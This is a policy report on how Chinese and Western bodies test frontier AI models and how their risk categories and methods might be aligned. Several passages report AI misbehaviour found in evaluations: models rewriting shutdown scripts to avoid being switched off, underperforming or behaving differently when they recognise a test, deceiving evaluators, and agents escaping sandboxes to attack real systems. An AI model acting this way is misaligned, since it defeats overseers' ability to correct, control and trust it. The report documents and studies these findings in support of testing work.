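# China's role in aligning frontier AI capability tests internationally

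## What a shared assessment would require

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Government bodies, laboratories and companies in China, the United States and Europe test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Chinese and Western bodies rank the risks differently, use different tests and rarely exchange results. A shared baseline would be a minimum set of risks, test methods and reporting rules that both sides accept.

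Some of the people who would have to build a shared assessment already talk to each other. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. The contributors included two of China's main testing bodies, the British government's testing institute and the European Union's AI Office. The resulting document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), lists tests for dangerous abilities and limits on acceptable risk among the "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals can share while giving up little competitive advantage. It compares this to the way Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but still cooperate on safety information. The document sets research priorities and does not bind any government.

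### What the tests measure

A capability assessment measures what a model can do. Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users. A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections stop harmful use.

Tests of a model's capability and tests of its safeguards cannot substitute for each other. A model may be able to guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure and still refuse when asked. Casper and colleagues cite research on capability, in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols, and a competition that tested safeguards, in which entrants found over 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI systems on the market. Counting refusals measures the safeguards but reveals little about the underlying capability, so some evaluators use versions of a model that have not been trained to refuse. If a Chinese laboratory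 published a refusal rate and a Western one published a capability score for the same model, the results could suggest opposite conclusions even if neither tester had made a mistake.

A capability score also depends on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and computation that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates having an ability (competence) from showing it (performance). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare the usual tight limits on computation to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and let each model use far more tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions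 from many disciplines, increasing the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised the average score by 11.9 percentage points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, increasing it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, although that gain was measured on 12 problems and varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark, the extra tokens added almost nothing.

The result that matters most for dangerous abilities came from 71 hacking exercises that the British institute had earlier given to ten models. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test did not measure their full ability.

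The software around a model also affects its score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that leaves out such details "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

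A tester who gets a model to write a working attack on a computer system has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't. Casper and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour a test uncovers as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Some recent models also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the evaluation could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's.

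### Four degrees of alignment

Two testing systems can align at four levels: a common vocabulary, common methods, an exchange of results, and acceptance of each other's results. Each level requires more of the two sides than the one before it.

A common vocabulary requires each side to state what it means by terms such as "loss of control" and work out which of the other side's terms correspond. They can do this without disclosing anything about their models or trusting each other. The work is dull and easy to skip, but *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (Asia Society, 2026), a briefing on the planned US–China talks about AI safety, warns that the two governments will talk past each other if one takes AI safety to mean mainly cyber defence while the other has in mind access to models for evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) already provides part of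 a vocabulary. It defines capabilities, evaluations, safeguards and several dozen related terms, and an advisory panel with nominees from China, the European Union and Britain commented on the text. The report does not list the United States among the nominating governments.

Shared methods require more labour and some openness about technique, but two laboratories could adopt them without showing each other their results. Casper and colleagues want every evaluation report to record the system version, the environment in which it ran, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a real risk. McFadyen and colleagues would also report the score at each level of computing effort and compare models given the same amount of computation.

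Trust begins to matter once the test questions themselves are shared, because a developer who has them can train a model on them and inflate its score. In biology or hacking, a good method for drawing out a model's ability is also useful to an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 document, says that some research on testing for dangerous capabilities is of mutual interest, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous ones could be sensitive to share. A common protocol with separate, private question sets would avoid much of the problem, but the scores would be less comparable.

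An exchange of results requires each side to tell a rival what its own companies' models can do. The sender has to trust the receiver's discretion, since reporting that a model is good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software also gives the receiver a hint about where to look. The receiver risks less because it can disbelieve what it reads. Governments are wary of publishing even the thresholds they test against. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities. Asia Society attributes the classification to concern that public thresholds could expose sensitive information about cyber operations.

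Acceptance means acting on the other side's result without repeating the test. It requires by far the most trust, especially when the test finds no dangerous capability. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a model can help make a nerve agent, it can share the test record so that a Western laboratory can try the same steps. But if it reports that the model cannot, a Western government has to believe that the testers were competent, that they tried hard and that nobody pressured them. The Chinese government would have to trust American testers in the same way.

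Deeper access to the model can replace some of that trust. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, an outside evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers, and knows little about the model. At the middle level, the evaluator gets partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the internals and gets comprehensive information from the developer. Casper and colleagues anticipate testing arrangements in which the evaluator never obtains the model's parameters and the developer never learns which tests the evaluator ran.

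Requests for access to AI systems are politically sensitive between China and the United States. Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful assessment requires access to the systems being tested, and Asia Society observes that Washington can easily read this as pressure for sensitive technology. Access is also unequal. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a Western laboratory can check a result about them without asking permission, but a Chinese laboratory cannot do the same for closed American models.

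### The bodies that would take part

Six Chinese bodies matter most.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, with authority over online content, algorithms and data security. Its registration system is the main gate that a generative AI service has to pass.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards.
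- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, of September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT that also tests models.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute that evaluates models. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers.
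- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions and describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

On the Western side there are three.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the American standards agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and it has no power to block a release.
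- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. It evaluates models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, among others, and publishes research on how to test.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Developers who have signed its code of practice undertake to report serious incidents to it.

These bodies do not correspond exactly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad and did not itself test models, although several of its members did, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American official looking for CAISI's counterpart will therefore find a network rather than a single agency, and the people who could discuss test methods work at its member institutions.

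Asia Society describes a further difficulty in both capitals, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. The people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and the agencies with that power mostly cannot run the tests. CAISI and CAICT could plausibly agree on how to run a biology test, but neither could promise that its government would hold back a model that failed.

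### Why the baseline needs China

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Chinese developers have become the main suppliers of models that anyone can download. The best-known American models are available only through their developers' own services or those of licensed partners.

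*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. The lead has since grown. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reported that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Fortune (2026) reported 3 billion downloads for Qwen, citing an Alibaba statement, but that figure includes other platforms. The March and August totals cover different sets of models, so they are not directly comparable.

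Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of customers. The models developers choose to build on are a better measure. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new adaptations of open models in February 2026 were based on a Chinese model. In South Korea, 49.3% of the 1,845 models that local accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 1.2% in 2023. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, attributes the South Korean figures to a think tank in that country. Developers who build on an open model also inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so one test of a widely used Qwen model can be relevant to thousands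 of products.

A developer cannot recall an open model after publishing it. Hugging Face can remove the model from its site, which will stop casual users, but copies survive on private machines and reappear elsewhere. Users can strip out the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples, and the developer cannot force a repair on copies that others hold. A safeguard test on the published version is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the model a week later, so evaluators have to rely more on the capability assessment. Casper and colleagues want developers of open models to deliberately retrain them for harm before release and measure the results.

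Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed American model could therefore appear in a downloadable one within a year, quite possibly from a Chinese developer. Western laboratories can test that model thoroughly only once everyone else has it too. Before release, when a bad result could still change the outcome, only the developer and anyone the developer or the Chinese government lets in can test it.

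How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are. Bengio and colleagues note that open release also lets many more researchers look for flaws, that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. A capability assessment is meant to determine which models are that weak.

### The order of the work

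Western testers first have to learn which Chinese bodies test models and what they test for, before anyone can match Chinese risk categories to Western ones. Once the categories are matched, the parties have to turn their red lines (the outcomes or abilities they agree to rule out) into thresholds, which are measurable test results that trigger a stated response.

Evidence about where Chinese models stand relative to those thresholds comes from their developers' disclosures and from outsiders' tests of the released weights. A model may behave differently in Chinese and in English, so testers need a way to compare results across languages. Both sides face legal and political barriers to exchanging those results, and methods that both can use need to be included in international standards. The two sides also have to choose whether to talk in official channels, such as the dialogue that Beijing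 announced after the US–China summit of May 2026, in international forums, or through intermediary organisations that both trust. Close observers disagree about whether the effort serves Western security at all, and how much of a baseline is worth building now depends on the answer.

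## How Chinese bodies test AI models

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in China must show that the service rarely produces forbidden content, but no comparable rule requires it to test for dangerous abilities. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI all test for these abilities, but developers either volunteer or are not involved. When a Chinese developer reports that a model has passed a safety test, a foreign evaluator first needs to find out whether the test covered forbidden content or dangerous abilities.

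| Tester | Developer's part | What the test covers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider, for registration with the CAC | Compulsory for public services that could sway opinion | 31 kinds of unwanted content; refusals | The test method and pass marks |
| CAICT | Companies apply | Content, attacks, coding, agents; frontier risks added in 2026 | Results, mostly without model names |
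| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None needed | Seven frontier risks | Technical reports |
| Concordia AI | None needed for its public platform; DeepSeek commissioned a separate test | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; loss of control | Risk indices and reports |

### The content test before release

The binding rule is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Technical documents add more specific requirements, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explained when the main document was still a draft. The final version is a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, and its test methods are in an appendix "for reference".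 But TC260 wrote it to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company seeking registration has little reason to use another standard.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to individuals, such as invading their privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, which count as risks in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not mention biological weapons, attacks on computer networks or escape from human control. A question about making a nerve agent might fall under terrorism or danger to health, but a provider can meet the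 standard without including such a question in its tests.

To run the test, a provider needs three banks of questions, which must cover every language the service supports and which the provider has to update at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky content. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20.
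- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model should answer. They deal with China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and with gender, age, occupation and health.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank and check the model's answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with software that uses keywords and classifiers. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They then draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

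Suppose a company tests a chatbot with the minimum sample sizes. Reviewers clear 930 of the 1,000 answers they read, and the software clears 945. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%), so it meets every numerical requirement. A more cautious chatbot gives 980 clean answers in both checks and refuses 299 of the 300 questions it should refuse, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%), all harmless questions about Chinese history and customs. It fails because a model has to meet every requirement, even though it produced far less of the content that the standard aims to prevent.

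The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a pass is limited evidence about any one of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 20 on a particular risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten. A model could answer all ten badly and still pass easily. Two companies' scores are also hard to compare if each wrote its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model during training and then retesting it. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but if the provider trains and retests the model on the same questions, the score is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

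It is a safeguard test and measures almost nothing about capability. It applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, said the industry's fierce competition and fast pace make it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are.

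The cyberspace regulator worries about many more risks than its test covers. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the regulator, listed five AI risks, as reported in Taiyuan News's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang warned of extreme loss of control, citing recent evaluations in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also said that AI makes it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics. Under "technological hegemony", another item on the list, Wang accused certain countries of concocting false test reports about large models to smear other countries' technology. If a foreign evaluator reports problems with a Chinese model to Beijing, some officials will probably see the report as such a smear.

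### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with China's AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. The first tests measured how well safeguards resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

In July 2025, CAICT published an assessment of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Although CAICT is state-backed, it published ratings of medium or high risk for 11 of the 15 Chinese models.

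However, most of CAICT's results do not name the models. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers) produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. A joint test with the payments company Ant Group was more specific, finding that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss these.

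Version 2.0, dated 10 February 2026, was the largest revision so far. The original benchmark covered content, resistance to attack, and applications. CAICT added the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), safety in specific industries such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Before this expansion, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Ding had at first overlooked the coding results and concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, so even a specialist who reads Chinese can lose track of CAICT's releases.

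The tests CAICT announced for its 2026 round covered only part of version 2.0 of the benchmark. They included tests of coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and agents. CAICT invited companies to register, planned to test their products in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results afterwards. AI Safety in China said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full set of frontier risks and publish the results. The first results of the year concerned agents that run on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

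By October 2026, CAICT had at least begun to examine loss of control. Hu Naying, deputy director of safety governance at its AI institute, described the work in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), an article on AI systems that overstep their bounds. CAICT had tried to reproduce the incidents in which foreign companies' models broke out of their tests. Under certain test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu added that some of the original evaluations had run with the public product's safeguards switched off, so their results are not a direct measure of the risk in everyday use. The article gives no model names, number of trials or success rates, but it does show that CAICT now tests how models tend to behave as well as the content they produce. It would be useful for a foreign laboratory that has run similar tests to ask for the protocol.

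Voluntary entry and anonymous results probably depend on each other. A company risks little by entering if a poor score is not published under its name, so CAICT can test more models. But the companies that enter may be the ones that expect to do well, and a foreign government cannot tell whether a model its citizens are downloading was rated "high risk".

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

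Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests come closest, among the Chinese ones, to what the British institute means by a capability assessment. The laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with a technical report that applied it, and calls this first edition F1.0. An incremental update, F1.5, followed in 2026, according to the project page of AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group.

The 2025 report covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The testers placed models in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk, using "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark intolerable risk. Green permits routine deployment with monitoring. Yellow calls for stronger protections and controlled deployment,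 and red calls for suspending development or deployment, but the laboratory cannot enforce any of these measures.

No model reached a red zone, and none crossed the yellow line in cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds. In biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. They wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to claim more, so the classification of these models remains unresolved.

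The 2026 version made the tests harder and closer to how people now use AI. To test cyber offence, the laboratory added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, a benchmark in which models try to exploit realistic computer systems. It found newer reasoning models considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. It also studied how agents that expand their own memory and tools as they work can come to behave in unintended ways, and it observed agents in online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

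The most useful result for outsiders is that when as little as 1% to 5% of the data was false, the models became dishonest in unrelated areas too. This finding is about propensity and matters especially for open-weight models. A developer tests the model as released, but a business that later adapts it with carelessly chosen data could unintentionally make it less honest, and the original test results would no longer apply.

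### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which opened in 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models, which makes it the closest thing to a common measure that a Chinese organisation has produced.

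The platform covers four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each one, Concordia AI runs the models on existing benchmarks. Some benchmarks, such as a test of knowledge that would help in a cyberattack, produce a capability score. Others, such as a measure of how often a model refuses harmful questions about biology, produce a safety score. A Risk Index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety.

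The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This measure tracks only the riskiest model to date, so it cannot fall. Among individual model families, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The index rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control, while OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every domain.

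The results behind the index are more informative than the index itself:

- The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40 in a year. On a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, it rose from 55.4 to 91.7.
- Four models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and two beat them at planning cloning experiments.
- On one set of dangerous biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.
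- Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 against 31 ways of getting round safeguards.
- On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI uses as an early sign of loss-of-control risk, four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that beat the experts on cloning, and GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on a test of reading DNA and protein sequences (71.5, compared with 79 for human experts). Both belong to families with consistently low risk indices. These low indices must come largely from the models' safeguards. Treating them as a measure of ability would be a serious mistake, especially for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards.

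Concordia AI also found that reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that, according to the first-quarter report, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform was released on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

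This finding is much more alarming than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report, but the two may not be directly comparable. The severalfold rise came with a new version of the platform, so it may partly reflect new tests or a new way of combining them. Rescoring older models under version 2.0 would separate changes in the models from changes in the measurement. Because the platform relies on benchmarks, crossing the threshold means that a model has reached a certain level of test scores. Testers still have to find out whether it gives real help to an attacker.

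Public benchmarks are good for comparing many models cheaply and tracking trends in their abilities and safeguards. Anyone in China or abroad can repeat the tests without a developer's permission, but developers can also train on the questions. Multiple-choice questions about pathogens cannot show whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory, and a low capability score may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. The index is best used to decide which models to assess more deeply.

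### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026, Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a deeper assessment done at the developer's request. It covers the platform's four domains and harmful manipulation. The testers compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested DeepSeek's model with and without additional guardrails, checked whether it might have seen the benchmark questions before, and read the logs for signs of cheating.

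They found that its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five domains. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeded human baselines on selected benchmarks and might help people without the relevant knowledge troubleshoot some laboratory work.

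The model's safeguards were weaker than its ordinary behaviour suggested. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The extra guardrails then raised the scores by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who download the model can run it without them.

In tests for loss of control, Concordia AI found that the model without guardrails rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. However, the model often recognised the well-known benchmarks on shutdown and misalignment as tests, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would, or treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. The 40% result is a good reason to run less recognisable tests, but it is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in an office.

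DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Those are respectable terms, although DeepSeek still chose the tester and can choose not to hire one next time. The evaluators had access to the model only through its programming interface, as an ordinary customer would, so they could not test what happens when somebody retrains the weights to cause harm, which is an important risk for an open-weight model.

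### Who has the authority to test

Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and tests no models itself. It launched around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and its members include Tsinghua University. Foreign institutes can send it invitations and reach Chinese experts through it. It does not license models or compel developers to submit them.

The common claim that China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models is accurate as a statement about legal power. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". In the article for Xinhua, CAICT official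 Hu Naying called for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and for new assessments after major updates or when a model gains new tools or permissions. Hu's call for these measures suggests that no regulator already requires them. Hu also acknowledged that China's methods for testing high-risk autonomous abilities still need work.

The claim is out of date as a statement about competence. Three Chinese organisations now test for loss of control, and two of them have published results on biological and chemical risks. The DeepSeek assessment shows that a leading developer will submit to an outside test and let the tester publish unwelcome findings. However, it is only one case, and if "0813" stands for 13 August, the results came out more than three months after that version of the model, too late to affect its release.

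CAISI also lacks the power to block an American release. In China, however, public services already have to pass a test controlled by the CAC, though it mainly covers content. Adding dangerous abilities to that test would require a new or revised standard. The people who could write it now sit on a working group on AI safety, which TC260 set up in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, AI Safety in China reported.

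## Matching Chinese and Western risk categories

Countries can recognise each other's evaluation results only if they mean the same thing by the risks they evaluate. The fullest official Chinese list of AI risks is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has revised every September since it first appeared in 2024. The framework is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026). Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary risk framework in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

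### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* came out on 9 September 2024 and had two main categories of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain, while application risks come from how people use it. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a consultancy's summary, divides application risks into four domains: networks, the real world, human cognition and ethics.

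The first version already included two of the dangers that most concern Western testers. One was that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The other was loss of control. TC260 could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

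Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, added a third division, derivative risks, which covers the effects of mass adoption on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives job replacement, energy use and threats to education as examples. Version 2.0 predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour, whereas the first version had referred only vaguely to changing views on employment.

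Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 also went further on catastrophic risks. TC260 warned that terrorists might use models that search outside documents to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it advised developers to keep such sensitive material out of the training data. It also gave the first authoritative Chinese account of the risks of open-weight models. A flaw in a base model can spread to the products that developers build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". TC260 added a sudden leap in intelligence to its loss-of-control risks and introduced a new governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also suggested circuit breakers for extreme situations.

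TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). They kept the three divisions and gave agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) their own headings under application risks. The agent risks include excessive permissions, misunderstood instructions, compromised tools and corrupted memory, and an appendix covers how to manage them.

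The most important change for foreign testers concerns loss of control. The first two versions treated it mainly as a future possibility, but version 3.0 describes reported cases. In these, models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolated test environments into real systems. TC260 now lists deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities among the risks of models themselves. It also says in the preface that models show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it. A Western researcher who knows only the 2024 text will therefore underestimate how much Chinese and Western descriptions now overlap.

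### The five risk levels

Version 1.0 introduced the idea of grading AI systems, and version 2.0 extended it to risks. SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence;
- the scale of the application.

The same factors appear in version 3.0, and TC260 wants the strength of the protective measures to match the level of risk.

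Under this system, risk levels apply to uses of AI rather than to models. For example, a small company might use an open-weight model to search its own product manuals, while an electricity company lets the same model control part of a regional grid. The model's abilities are identical in both cases, but the scenario and scale are very different, so the first use could be low risk and the second major.

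Western developers' frameworks for frontier risk mostly grade the model's abilities, such as whether it could give serious help to somebody making a weapon. A capability assessment provides evidence about only one of the three Chinese factors, the level of intelligence. A Chinese regulator who received a Western laboratory's result would still need to know where and how widely people would use the model. Translating China's "major risk" as the second-highest level of a Western framework would therefore be a mistake.

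The Chinese levels may also differ between industries, because TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the grading system. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

It may be easier to agree on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets a level of harm that includes at least billions of dollars in damage. It matches this level to the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disaster relief and to "catastrophic risk" in Senate Bill 53, California's law on frontier AI. The two sides could use such a scale without first agreeing on which risks are most likely. TC260's version 3.0 leaves room for such a scale by calling for research into consensus-based guidelines on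 catastrophic AI risks. Setting measurable thresholds for models would still require separate work.

### Comparing the lists

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the whole life of a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

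Western developers' lists are similar but not identical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several companies' frameworks with the code, including Anthropic's of May 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025. These two frameworks both cover biological and chemical weapons and AI that could accelerate AI research, and OpenAI's also covers cyber offence. Google DeepMind's framework covers all four of the EU's subjects.

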